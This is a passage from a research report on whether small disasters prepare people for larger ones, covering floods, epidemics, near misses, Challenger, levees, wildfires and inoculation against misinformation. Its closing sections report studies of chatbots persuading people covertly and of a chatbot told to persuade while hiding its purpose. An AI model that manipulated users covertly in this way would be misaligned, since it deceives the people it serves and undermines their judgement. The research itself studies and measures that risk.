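Vulnerability to floods has been falling in Europe for decades, and 22 of the 45 pairs are European. *Attribution of flood impacts shows strong benefits of adaptation in Europe* (Paprotny, Tilloy and colleagues, 2025) modelled 1,729 floods between 1950 and 2020 to estimate how much harm each would have done if Europe had stayed as vulnerable as it was in 1950. According to the University of Potsdam's *70 years of data show adaptation reducing Europe's flood losses* (2025), the decline in vulnerability reduced economic losses by 63% and deaths by 52%. Part of the decline came from better warnings and from precautions people took after a flood. But about half of Europe's homes date from after 1950, and the economy has shifted away from farming and industry, which also changed how much damage a flood does.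 We should therefore expect vulnerability to fall somewhat over 16 years even in a town that has not flooded.

### Warnings carry over better than walls

In September 2024, Central Europe had by far its heaviest four-day rainfall on record. World Weather Attribution's *Climate change and high exposure increased costs and disruption to lives* (2024) gives a provisional count of 24 deaths, compared with 232 in the floods of 2002 and at least 100 in 1997, when fewer countries flooded. Forecasters predicted the 2024 floods, and officials evacuated people and released water from reservoirs in advance. The floods still caused several billion euros of damage, and in many places the water overwhelmed defences built after the earlier floods.

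The three floods did not strike exactly the same places, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that protection for people carries over to larger events better than protection for property. An evacuation can work against a flood of almost any size if forecasters recognise the danger and people leave, but houses cannot be evacuated, and the levees that protect them have a fixed height.

Neither condition held well enough in Germany's Ahr valley in July 2021. *Causes of the exceptionally high number of fatalities in the Ahr valley* (Rhein and Kreibich, 2025) reports that a flood killed 190 people in Germany, 134 of them in the valley. All of the country's inland floods from 1980 to 2020 had killed 159. The valley had also flooded in June 2016, when the river reached 236 cubic metres per second, the highest flow its main gauge had measured, according to Heimatjahrbuch Kreis Ahrweiler's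 *Das Ahr Hochwasser im Juli 2021* (2023). Officials put the once-in-a-century flood at 241, so the 2016 flood seemed to be roughly the worst the valley needed to plan for. Climate Change Post's *Germany's 2021 flood could have been much worse* puts the 2021 peak at three to more than four times the previous measured record.

People in the valley could have learned from its archives, though not from the flood of 2016, that such floods were possible. Researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology pointed out in a press release (KIT, 2021) that the river's flow had reached about 500 cubic metres per second in 1910 and perhaps 1,100 in 1804, but that the flood maps used only measurements made after 1947. A house in the village of Dernau has marks showing how high the water came in both years.

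### South Korea after MERS

Epidemics allow a similar comparison, because only some countries had a serious outbreak of a related virus before COVID-19. In 2015 a single traveller brought MERS, a severe respiratory disease caused by a coronavirus, to South Korea. It infected 186 people, mostly through hospitals, and killed at least 36, according to *Steering the Private Sector in COVID-19 Diagnostic Test Kit Development*. Testing expanded slowly. *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea* explains that the national disease control agency at first did all the tests itself and brought in regional laboratories only at the end of May, after the virus had begun to spread within hospitals. Private laboratories and hospitals followed over the next week.

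In 2016, Korea's health ministry published an account of what had gone wrong. Its main lesson, according to *Biodefense and emergency use authorization*, was that a delay in diagnosing even one patient could let that person infect many others. The legislature required the government to disclose information during an epidemic. Korea also created a fast route for approving tests in an emergency, and hospitals added isolation rooms that keep contaminated air from escaping.

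In January 2020, before Korea had reported a case of COVID-19, health officials were working with biotechnology firms on test kits. Approved kits were in use by about the first week of February, and the country could soon do more than 15,000 tests a day, according to *Public Health Emergency and Crisis Management*. This is one of the clearest examples of adaptation in the disaster literature, because the new procedure addressed what had failed in 2015.

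The preparations specific to MERS helped less. *COVID-19 legislative response and challenges in Republic of Korea* notes that most of the reforms targeted infection in hospitals, whereas COVID-19 spread through the whole community, so legislators had to add rules on social distancing and support for vulnerable people. When hospitals filled up in March 2020, officials and companies improvised by turning training centres owned by Samsung, LG and other firms into treatment centres, which admitted more than 3,000 patients within three weeks.

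Korea also had advantages unrelated to MERS. It had a well-developed biotechnology industry. *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic* mentions that it also had among the most hospital beds per person in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Some Korean experts thought the country had prepared too little. *COVID-19 in South Korea* reports that the specialised hospitals planned for infectious diseases had not been built and that the disease control agency was still not independent of the ministry.

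Before MERS, Korea had also responded poorly to SARS, another coronavirus disease, in 2003 and to the influenza pandemic of 2009, according to *Lessons Learned from Battling COVID-19*. If so, those two epidemics had not prepared it for MERS. Unlike them, MERS did serious damage inside the country and exposed particular failures that the government then set out to fix.

### Taiwan after SARS

SARS infected at least 346 people in Taiwan in 2003 and killed at least 37. On 31 December 2019, the day China reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, Taiwan began health checks on board flights from the city. *Tourism under the Early Phase of COVID-19 in Four APEC Economies* reports that from 5 January officials screened for 26 viruses in recent travellers from Wuhan who had symptoms. They opened a central command centre on 20 January, and it coordinated more than 100 measures in the first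 50 days, from border controls to rationing masks.

Some of these measures addressed problems from 2003. *Enhancing Data Linkage to Break the Chain of COVID-19 Spread* reports that infected travellers hid where they had been during SARS to avoid quarantine. In 2020 Taiwan linked travel records to its national health insurance database so doctors could see where a patient had been. American researchers had predicted in January that Taiwan would have the second-worst outbreak in the world because of its close ties with China. By the end of November, Taiwan had recorded 679 cases and 7 deaths.

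It is hard to say how much of this success was due to SARS. Taiwan is an island, which makes its borders easier to control, and it had a database to link only because it has a single national health insurer. *Policy Decisions and Use of Information Technology to Fight Coronavirus Disease, Taiwan* credits SARS alongside a strong public health network and cooperation between government departments. *Enhancing Data Linkage* argues that countries with more than 100 SARS cases generally did well against COVID-19, but there were only a handful of these countries, nearly all in East and Southeast Asia. Canada also had a deadly SARS outbreak, centred on Toronto, but lost far more people to COVID-19 in 2020 than Taiwan or South Korea.

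### The pandemic that was milder than expected

The mild influenza pandemic of 2009 reached nearly every country, but many were still not ready for the worse pandemic of 2020. Many governments concluded that they had overreacted in 2009 because they had bought large amounts of vaccine that they never used. The United States distributed about 85 million high-filtration masks from its national stockpile that year and replaced few of them. France had more than a billion masks in reserve around that time, but only a little over 100 million usable surgical masks at the start of 2020. Britain wrote a new pandemic plan in 2011, but designed it for influenza.

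Taiwan again seems to be an exception. *Lessons learned from Taiwan's response to the COVID-19 pandemic* credits the experience of 2009, as well as SARS, with laying the foundation for Taiwan's preparations. The 2009 pandemic therefore led one government to strengthen its defences and others to let theirs run down. Governments can read a mild epidemic either as a lucky escape or as proof that the danger was exaggerated.

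### Who turns a disaster into a reform?

A flood or an epidemic changes a society's defences only if somebody investigates what failed, finds the money to fix it and, often, changes the law. In *Under which conditions do extreme events support a paradigm shift?*, Glaus, Gavilano and Ingold (2024) found that only three of 13 major floods in Switzerland between 1848 and 2020 led to a fundamental change in policy. The country adopted national river engineering after the 1868 flood, gave priority to planning where people may build after the 1987 flood, and combined warnings, planning and engineering after the 2005 flood.

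Those were the three most expensive floods, but cost was only part of the explanation. Each time, an organised group already had a reform ready. Swiss foresters had been arguing before 1868 that cutting down trees made floods worse, and environmental groups had campaigned for decades before 1987. The 1978 flood cost nearly a billion francs and strengthened the case for marking out danger zones, yet the planning law passed a year later left them out. Press and parliamentary attention seemed to matter little, since the 1987 flood attracted hardly any. Three cases are not many to generalise from, and the study looked only for fundamental shifts, so it would have missed smaller changes, such as a town raising its embankments after one of the other ten floods.

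If the Swiss pattern holds elsewhere, small disasters may do little to prepare a society for large ones, because they are less likely to lead to reform. To be useful, a small disaster would have to do enough damage to prompt the government to make changes, but not so much that it could no longer act.

Households may also struggle to prepare soon after a severe flood. *Exploring the Intention–Behavior Relationship in Flood Adaptation Using Longitudinal Data* found that people who had recently been through their worst flood became more likely to say they would prepare equipment for the next one, but no more likely to do it. The researchers suggest that these people had not yet recovered. People who regularly experienced large floods were more likely to have adapted their homes.

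Speed probably matters too, because attention fades and officials move on. Korea published its inquiry within about a year of MERS, and Indonesia founded its disaster agency the year after the 2007 flood. But these examples are weak evidence because they come from places that later did well, and Cape Town also built and planned after its first drought. In July 2026, at a memorial in the Ahr valley, the German chancellor said the disaster had led to new rules and more work on flood prevention. Clean Energy Wire's report on his speech, *Germany’s adaptation efforts still lagging five years after Ahr Valley flood disaster*, takes its headline from an expert's less favourable view.

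## When does surviving a hazard make people less careful?

People tend to become less careful after surviving a hazard if the outcome looks like a success and nobody works out how close it came to failure. They can also become less careful when conditions worsen too slowly to notice, or when a defence stops the small events that would have reminded them of the danger. Preventing every small event can be a mistake, as the history of American wildfires suggests.

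### Lucky escapes

A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but by luck did not. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed or narrowly escaped failure. Participants rated the manager who narrowly escaped failure about as highly as the one who succeeded.

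*Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) tested whether near misses change what people do. About 100 people imagined they had just bought a house in a hurricane-prone area and decided whether to insure it against flooding. Some heard nothing about earlier storms, some heard of a near miss the year before, and some heard of near misses in each of the past three seasons. People who had heard of near misses were less likely to buy insurance, even if they had a special interest in risk and natural disasters.

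Whether it is a mistake to become less careful after surviving a hazard depends on what people already know. Suppose a family thinks a hurricane has either a 10% or a 50% chance of flooding its house, and considers them equally likely. Its estimate is then 30%. If a hurricane passes and the house stays dry, the family should lower its estimate to about 24%, because a dry house is more likely if the lower figure is right. But if a surveyor with good data has put the chance at 30%, one hurricane without flooding is little reason to change it.

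In their second experiment, the researchers varied the stated probability of hurricane damage and asked people whether they would evacuate. Those who had heard of a near miss were still less willing to leave. The 2008 experiments suggest why. People felt safer after a near miss without necessarily thinking that failure had become less likely.

How people respond to a near miss depends on how they interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took more risks if they saw the near miss as a disaster that did not happen, but not if they saw it as one that almost happened. For example, "the storm missed our house" is reassuring, while "the storm dropped a tree on the bed where our son usually sleeps" is not. The pattern held for decisions about hurricane evacuations, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling.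 However, people who heard about an alarming near miss were only about as likely to take precautions as people who heard about none.

These experiments used imaginary situations, and the evidence from real hurricanes is less clear. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a study of South Carolina residents who prepared for Hurricane Bertha in 1996, only to see it strike North Carolina. Their "premature evacuations" had only a minor effect on whether they evacuated before Hurricane Fran later that year.

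De Wolf, Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, interviewed 871 Florida residents in 2019 while a Category 5 hurricane was heading towards them. The hurricane never made landfall in Florida. The researchers questioned 255 of them again some months later and found them less worried about flooding than during the threat. Almost anyone would be less worried once the threat had passed, and without a survey from before it, nobody can tell whether the near miss left them less worried than they had been originally.

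The share of people in Florida with insurance gradually fell after the severe hurricane seasons of 2004 and 2005, according to the University of Georgia's *Study of insurance demand finds errant behavior after disasters*. David Eckles, one of the researchers, thinks people lowered their estimate of the risk after each year without a loss. He also thinks they had bought too much insurance right after the hurricanes, so some of the decline was sensible.

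### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The space shuttle's booster rockets were built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against burning gas. After the second flight, in 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded one of the rings, which the design did not allow for. Their tests suggested that a ring could lose considerably more rubber and still seal, so they judged the erosion acceptable. After some later flights, they found worse damage, including signs that gas had leaked past the first ring. On 28 January 1986, after 24 successful missions, a joint failed during an unusually cold launch. The shuttle Challenger broke apart, killing all seven people on board.

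The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance" in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. In her account, the engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, followed their own rules. They analysed each surprise, set a limit on acceptable damage and recorded their reasons. When a shuttle returned with damage inside the limit, this seemed to confirm the limit. When the damage went beyond it, they did a new analysis and accepted more, and no step looked reckless at the time.

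Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission on the accident, explained the flaw in this reasoning. The rings were not supposed to erode at all, so any erosion meant that the engineers did not fully understand the joint. They could not predict from the rubber that was left how much the next flight would burn away.

They also misread their own records. The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers argued that the cold would stop the rings from sealing. But like the analysts who studied only the returning bombers, the people in that discussion focused on flights with damaged rings and left out the undamaged flights they needed for comparison. Some of the flights with damage had taken off in warm weather, so temperature did not seem to matter much. When the commission later included the undamaged flights, it found that rings had been damaged on all four flights launched with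 the joints at about 17 °C or below, but on only three of the 20 launched at about 19 °C or above.

The main dispute over Vaughan's account is whether it makes a culpable decision look innocent. Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers, had warned his managers in July 1985 that the joints could cause deaths. The day before the launch, he and his colleagues recommended waiting. NASA officials challenged them, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, which the commission attributed to a wish to accommodate a major customer. Those who consider the decision culpable argue that the engineers had not come to see the damage as normal and that the managers gave in to pressure. Vaughan accepted that the pressure was real but argued that the engineers' evidence about temperature looked weak by the standards everyone at NASA normally applied, and that the same engineers had approved earlier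 flights with known damage.

Vaughan explains well why the shuttle was still flying in 1986 with a fault first seen in 1981, but the commission's explanation seems more convincing for the night before the launch, when the people who knew the joint best asked for a delay and did not get it. Neither account shows how often accepting a deviation is a mistake, because organisations accept many deviations that never cause an accident, and few people write about those cases.

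### When the normal keeps moving

NASA's engineers measured the damage after each flight, but people who live through a slow change often compare it only with what they remember, and what they consider normal shifts as they get used to new conditions. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly called this the shifting baseline syndrome in 1995.

*Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) measured how quickly people's sense of normal weather changes. The researchers collected 2.18 billion tweets posted in the United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and counted how many in each county and week mentioned the weather. They compared each week's temperature with the average for the same place and time of year in the 1980s. Unusual cold in a cold season drew extra comment at first, but after about five years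 of such cold, people no longer remarked on it. The researchers estimated that people judge what is normal by the weather of two to eight years ago, especially two to four years ago.

The researchers tested whether people had stopped mentioning the cold because they had learned to cope with it. They measured the mood of tweets that did not mention the weather. Extreme cold and humid heat still made these tweets more negative after five to ten years of exposure. In this report's terms, people had habituated without adapting.

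The result for heat comes from a smaller sample and is less precise. Mood is also only one measure of harm. Air conditioning could make a family safer in a heatwave even if they complain just as much. Moore and colleagues add that floods, storms and fires may be harder to get used to than average temperatures.

A moving baseline can hide a very large change if the change is steady. Suppose a place warms by 0.05 °C a year, and people compare each year with the weather of about four years earlier. They always notice a difference of about 0.2 °C, even after 80 years, when the place is 4 °C warmer. If the same warming took 20 years, they would notice a difference of 0.8 °C. When Moore and colleagues applied their estimated baseline to climate projections with high emissions, they found that about a quarter of the years in this century would feel cooler than normal to Americans. Small steps may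 be easier to cope with, but they are also easier to miss, so anyone who relies on gradual exposure needs a fixed baseline, such as a measurement from before the exposure began.

### Defences that invite people into danger

People also relax when they think they are protected. Wong-Parodi, Relihan and Garfin (2024), in *A longitudinal investigation of risk perceptions and adaptation behavior*, surveyed 2,774 residents of Texas and Florida five times between 2017 and 2022. As people did more to prepare for hurricanes, they came to see less risk of injury or damage to their homes, particularly when no storm was around. They may be right, since storm shutters make a house safer. But the researchers worry that people who feel protected will stop preparing while storms get stronger. More than half of those surveyed expected future hurricanes to be no worse than today's.

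A levee keeps out small floods, so the land behind it seems safe and people build there. A flood too big for the levee can then do more damage because there is more to destroy. The geographer Gilbert White described this "levee effect" in the 1940s.

New Orleans is a particularly clear case because officials planned for new development behind its levees. After Hurricane Betsy flooded parts of the city in 1965, Congress approved a larger levee system. The planning researcher Raymond Burby pointed out in 2006 that only 21% of the benefits used to justify the project came from protecting existing property. The other 79% was to come from new development that the levees would make possible. In 2005, Hurricane Katrina flooded about 80% of the city. Some of the flood walls failed at water levels they should have withstood, so bad engineering was to blame as well as the new development.

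A levee can be worthwhile even if it attracts development. Suppose a river floods 100 houses once every ten years, an average of ten a year. A levee that fails only once a century reduces the average to one. If the town then grows to 500 houses, the average rises to five, still half the original. It would exceed the original only if the town grew to more than 1,000 houses. But when the levee fails in the town of 500, all the houses flood at once, and most of their owners have never seen the river flood. A town may find this rare large loss much harder to recover from than frequent small ones.

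Towns also grow for other reasons, and governments often build levees where they already expect growth. In 2023 Ding and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing American flood plains with the counties around them. After levees were built, urban growth sped up more on the protected land than in the surrounding counties. This supports the levee effect, although governments may still have chosen to protect land where they expected faster growth.

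### Putting out every fire

Preventing every small hazard can make later ones worse, even though small hazards can teach people the wrong lesson. For most of the twentieth century, American agencies tried to put out every wildfire quickly, and they still stop the great majority while the fires are small. In dry forests that used to burn every decade or two, small fires cleared away dead wood and young trees. Without those fires, this fuel builds up, and a fire that escapes control burns hotter.

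Kreider and colleagues argued in *Nature Communications* in 2024 that fire suppression makes the remaining fires more severe, even without extra fuel. Firefighters can usually put out a fire on a cool, damp day but often fail on a hot, windy one, so the fires that escape are mostly severe. The researchers call this the "suppression bias". In their simulations, it raised the average severity of fires by as much as a century of fuel build-up or climate change did. The area burned each year also grew three to five times faster than in simulations where nobody put fires out.

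A rise in the average severity of fires does not by itself show that suppression does harm. If 90 of 100 fires are mild and firefighters put out all 90, the remaining fires are much more severe on average, but nobody is worse off unless the mild fires were doing some good. The case against putting out every fire therefore depends on the benefits of mild fires, for which there is good evidence.

In prescribed burning, crews light low fires in mild weather. In 2024, Davis and colleagues pooled 40 studies of conifer forests in the western United States and found that later wildfires were roughly 60 to 70% less severe where crews had burned, with or without thinning the trees first, than in untreated forest. Thinning alone helped less, because it leaves fuel on the ground. The benefit fell by more than half after ten years, so crews have to keep burning, much as allergic children in oral immunotherapy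 have to keep eating peanuts. Prescribed burns can also get out of control, as in 2022, when US Forest Service burns in New Mexico grew into the largest wildfire in the state's recorded history and destroyed hundreds of homes.

A mild fire protects a forest by burning fuel that would otherwise feed a severe fire, whether or not anyone learns from it. Few hazards to a society work this way. A small bank fraud doesn't use up the supply of fraudsters, so it can protect customers only if someone learns from it. The wildfire evidence is a good reason not to assume that fewer small events always mean less harm, but it gives little support for thinking that small events are generally useful.

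### Who decides whether it was a warning?

American airlines have had so few crashes that they must learn mostly from near misses. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, examined how well they do this, using data from 1990 to 2007. According to Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015), airlines learned from a near miss if it belonged to a recognised category that people knew had caused accidents before. They may not have learned from the others. So near misses help most with dangers that people already understand, and least with new ones.

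Leaders can influence whether their staff recognise near misses. Design World reports on another study co-written by Madsen, which examined problems during unmanned NASA missions between 1989 and 2010. People were more likely to recognise a near miss when leaders emphasised safety over goals such as efficiency, and when the project seemed important.

It also helps if investigators have nothing to gain from calling the event a success. An organisation trying to keep to a schedule, whether for rockets or AI systems, has a reason to believe the reassuring interpretation. In American nuclear power, "near miss" refers to an event serious enough for the regulator to send an inspection team, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Lessons Learned from “Lessons Learned”*. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes in confidence to a programme run by NASA,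 which has no power to take away their licences.

Investigators can still learn too narrow a lesson. After Challenger, NASA redesigned the booster joint, and it never failed again. But pieces of insulating foam kept breaking off the fuel tank and hitting the shuttles, and because the shuttles kept coming home, managers came to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. In 2003, a piece of foam made a hole in the wing of the shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its return, killing another seven people. The investigation board recommended that an independent authority, with no responsibility for the programme's costs or schedule, decide whether the shuttle could depart from its technical requirements.

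## Can people be inoculated against manipulation?

Exposure to a weakened dose of manipulation can teach people to resist it, at least for a few weeks, if someone also explains what is wrong with it. Without that explanation, exposure tends to teach them nothing or make them easier to fool. Psychologists have run controlled experiments on this since the 1960s, and these are the most direct test of the vaccine idea on a social hazard.

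### A weak argument and its refutation

The American psychologist William McGuire began with beliefs that hardly anyone questions, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. He thought these beliefs were vulnerable because their holders had never had to defend them, just as a child raised in a germ-free room is vulnerable to infection. In an experiment he published with Demetrios Papageorgis in 1961, students who read no attack on these beliefs rated their agreement at about 12.6 out of 15, while students who read an attack rated it at about 6.6.

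Other students had prepared for the attack two days earlier. Those who had studied only arguments for the belief ended at about 7.4, hardly better than students with no preparation. Those who had studied a few arguments against it, each with a refutation, ended at about 10.3.

McGuire's inoculation theory attributes the difference to two factors. A warning of an attack gives people a reason to prepare, and seeing a weak argument refuted gives them material to prepare with. In a further experiment, students resisted arguments they had not seen refuted almost as well as those they had.

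### Teaching the trick instead of the fact

Nobody can refute every falsehood in advance, so researchers now often teach people to recognise the techniques that many falsehoods share, an approach known as "prebunking". In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) made five 90-second videos, each about one technique, such as scapegoating or presenting two options as the only ones. They used each video to warn viewers about the technique, explain it and give a harmless, humorous example.

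In six laboratory experiments with 6,464 people, half watched one of these videos and half an unrelated one. They then rated ten social media posts, some of which used the technique. In the first five experiments, the videos improved people's ability to recognise the technique by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations. The improvements in people's judgement of which posts to trust (0.10 to 0.32) and which to share (0.10 to 0.22) were smaller, and some of them could be due to chance.

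The researchers then showed two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube. Within a day, some viewers saw a headline and had to name the manipulation technique in it. One headline presented better schools and safer streets as if people had to choose between them. The researchers compared 11,432 answers from viewers with 11,200 from similar users who had not seen the videos. The viewers did better, but the effect (0.09 on a scale for comparing proportions) fell just short of 0.10, which the researchers had set beforehand as the smallest worthwhile effect. If half of people would otherwise answer a question correctly, an effect of this size would mean 4 or 5 more correct answers per hundred. Advertisements are cheap, so this could still be worthwhile.

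Naming a technique in a quiz is also easier than noticing it while scrolling. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) reports on a more realistic test. *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic* (McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues, 2023) reports better results from 2,430 people on a simulated platform, where inoculation reduced engagement with misinformation more than labelling posts as false did.

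Persuading people to accept the treatment is a problem here too. In *Inoculation hesitancy* (2024), Johnson and Madsen found that people thought they were better than average at spotting misinformation, and that others would benefit more from inoculation than they would themselves.

### How quickly the protection fades

In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (2025), Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues followed people for about a month in five experiments with 11,759 participants. They tested a text about the scientific consensus on climate change, a video about emotional language, and *Bad News*, a game in which players learn how misinformation works by spreading made-up examples. The table shows how much better inoculated participants did than those without inoculation, in standard deviations.

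| Inoculation | At once | After 8–9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video | 0.30 | – | 0.23 | 0.44 |

The text had an advantage because the researchers tested people on the same claim it covered. It also raised people's estimate of the consensus from 85% to 92%, even though they read misinformation afterwards, so it worked partly as an ordinary lesson. The evidence on videos is mixed. The figures in the table come from the last experiment, but elsewhere in the paper the researchers conclude that the effects of videos were no longer significant within two weeks.

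The booster in the video row explained the technique again. Reminding people of the threat without re-explaining the technique (0.26) or repeating the original video (0.25) barely helped. How much people remembered predicted their resistance better than how motivated they felt. McGuire's warning therefore seems to matter less than his refutation, and the protection fades much as memory of other lessons does. Maertens and colleagues caution that psychological inoculation is weaker than a vaccine and wears off sooner.

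### Better judgement or more suspicion?

Critics argue that some inoculation just makes people more skeptical of all news, true or false. Suppose a woman sees ten true headlines and ten false ones, and believes eight of the true ones and four of the false ones. After playing a game about misinformation, she believes six true ones and two false ones. She believes fewer falsehoods but is no better at telling true headlines from false ones. This could leave her worse off outside the laboratory, where most news is true. If 95 of every 100 headlines she reads are true, she now rejects 19 more true ones and only one more false one.

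Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed the data on *Bad News* with a method that separates judgement from suspicion. *Re-examining the bad news game* (2025) reports that, in all but two cases, they found more suspicion and no improvement in judgement. The 2025 paper also found no improvement in judgement with Indian headlines. The game's score of 0.78 in the table measures only how unreliable people thought the misleading posts were, so it does not show whether their judgement improved.

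The video experiments are less open to the criticism that inoculation just makes people more suspicious. The researchers measured the gap between people's ratings of manipulative and neutral posts, which would stay the same if both ratings fell equally. In 2025, Simchon and colleagues, including van der Linden, pooled 33 inoculation experiments with about 37,000 participants and found that inoculation improved people's judgement without a general rise in suspicion. The criticism therefore seems sound for *Bad News* but not for inoculation in general.

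An earlier meta-analysis, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (2023), is harder to rely on. Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2025) raised "serious concerns" about its methods in *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*. In a *Correction* (2025), Lu, Hu and colleagues clarified that they had not restricted the meta-analysis to randomised trials.

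### Falsehoods without a refutation

Most people encounter falsehoods with no warning and no refutation. Repetition then makes a statement seem truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino demonstrated it in 1977 by asking students to rate plausible statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. Belief in the repeated statements rose, whether they were true or false, while belief in new ones did not.

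Knowledge offers limited protection against repeated falsehoods. Fazio and colleagues found in 2015 that repetition made people more inclined to accept statements that contradicted what they knew. In 2018, Pennycook, Cannon and Rand found that seeing a fake headline once made it seem more accurate later, even when it was labeled as disputed by fact-checkers. Repetition did not make wildly implausible claims, such as that the earth is a perfect square, seem more accurate.

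Hassan and Barber (2021) repeated statements up to 27 times and found that belief rose most at the second encounter and by less with each one after that. Even a little exposure to a falsehood is therefore unsafe. In this report's terms, exposure to a falsehood without a refutation sensitizes people to it, while exposure with one can help them adapt.

### What deepfakes teach

Deepfakes are realistic fake videos or recordings made with AI. Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) showed 2,005 British people versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. Few people believed the fake, but over a third of those who saw a short clip were unsure whether it was real, compared with just over a quarter of those who saw the full video, which reveals the trick at the end. People who were unsure also trusted news on social media less.

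Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow found in 2022 that warning people about deepfakes made them more likely to dismiss genuine political videos as fake and did not help them spot deepfakes. Critics of *Bad News* describe the same outcome, which gives politicians an easy way to deny real recordings.

Groh and colleagues had better results with still images. They showed more than 15,000 people pairs of photographs, asked which one an AI system had altered by removing an object, and told them after each guess whether they were right. People's accuracy rose by over ten percentage points within ten images. But that was an early system with characteristic flaws, and people who learn to spot one generation of fakes may be unable to spot the next. People also seldom get such feedback outside an experiment.

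### How persuasive is AI?

Chatbots can now change people's minds in conversation better than skilled humans can. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, several of them at the British government's AI Security Institute, compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. On policy issues, elite competitive debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. AI also shifted opinions by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did, and raised more than three times as much money for charity as they did.

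AI's advantage came largely from volume. AI wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. People were poor at noticing inaccurate claims. The share of such claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people felt that their partner had lied.

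Among people the researchers questioned again five to ten months later, the shift due to AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is encouraging if such conversations are rare, because people mostly recover between them. Hackenburg and colleagues did not establish whether frequent conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested slower exposure to persuasion. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open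 conversation.

Slow, covert exposure did little harm here, but the covert chatbot had to wait for the topic to arise, so its users may have met far fewer arguments in eight weeks than the others met in one conversation. The comparison therefore doesn't test the effect of spreading the same dose over time. The experiment also doesn't show whether slow exposure builds resistance, because nobody had the open conversation after eight weeks of covert argument.

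The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger of chatbots, because chatbots cannot force people into a debate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise argues that the persuasive power AI shows in studies has not carried over into the real world. If so, people have had little practice at resisting AI persuasion.

### Does experience with chatbots make people harder to persuade?

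The closest test is in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). In one experiment, students answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer with some students and for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student felt almost certain about. The table shows how many students it talked out of the right answer.

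| After each conversation, students | Assistant right four times | Assistant wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Learned the correct answer | 67% | 21% |
| Did not learn it | 38% | 48% |

Students who learned the correct answers became wary of the bad assistant. Those who didn't were not clearly warier of it than of the good one, since the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. In another experiment, where students were less sure of their own answer to the final question, 61% accepted the assistant's advice even after seeing it proved wrong four times.

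The 67% is perhaps more worrying. These students had checked the assistant four times and found it right every time, so trusting it was reasonable, but most then gave up a correct answer for a false one. Chatbots are right far more often than wrong on most everyday questions, so ordinary experience may teach people to trust chatbots and leave those people more exposed if one later misleads them on purpose.

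Being misled may not make people warier either. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had chatbots argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. Those who heard the case for a conspiracy theory reported more trust in AI afterwards than those who heard the case against one, but later corrections reversed the effect on belief.

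A short warning can protect people without any such experience. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), Orchinik and Rand told some participants that developers and users can instruct chatbots to persuade and to present one side of an issue. The warning roughly halved the change in political opinion among 3,208 Americans and did not significantly reduce their general trust in AI. The experiments did not test whether it also made people more resistant to accurate arguments.

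The content of the warning matters. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a persuasive chatbot. Opinions shifted by 12.6 points with no label and 13.1 with a label saying the content was AI-generated, which nearly everyone had already realised. When people also saw the chatbot's instructions to persuade them and hide its purpose, the shift fell to 6.3. The researchers suspect such notices will work less well as people get used to them, just as the nurses got used to their alarms.

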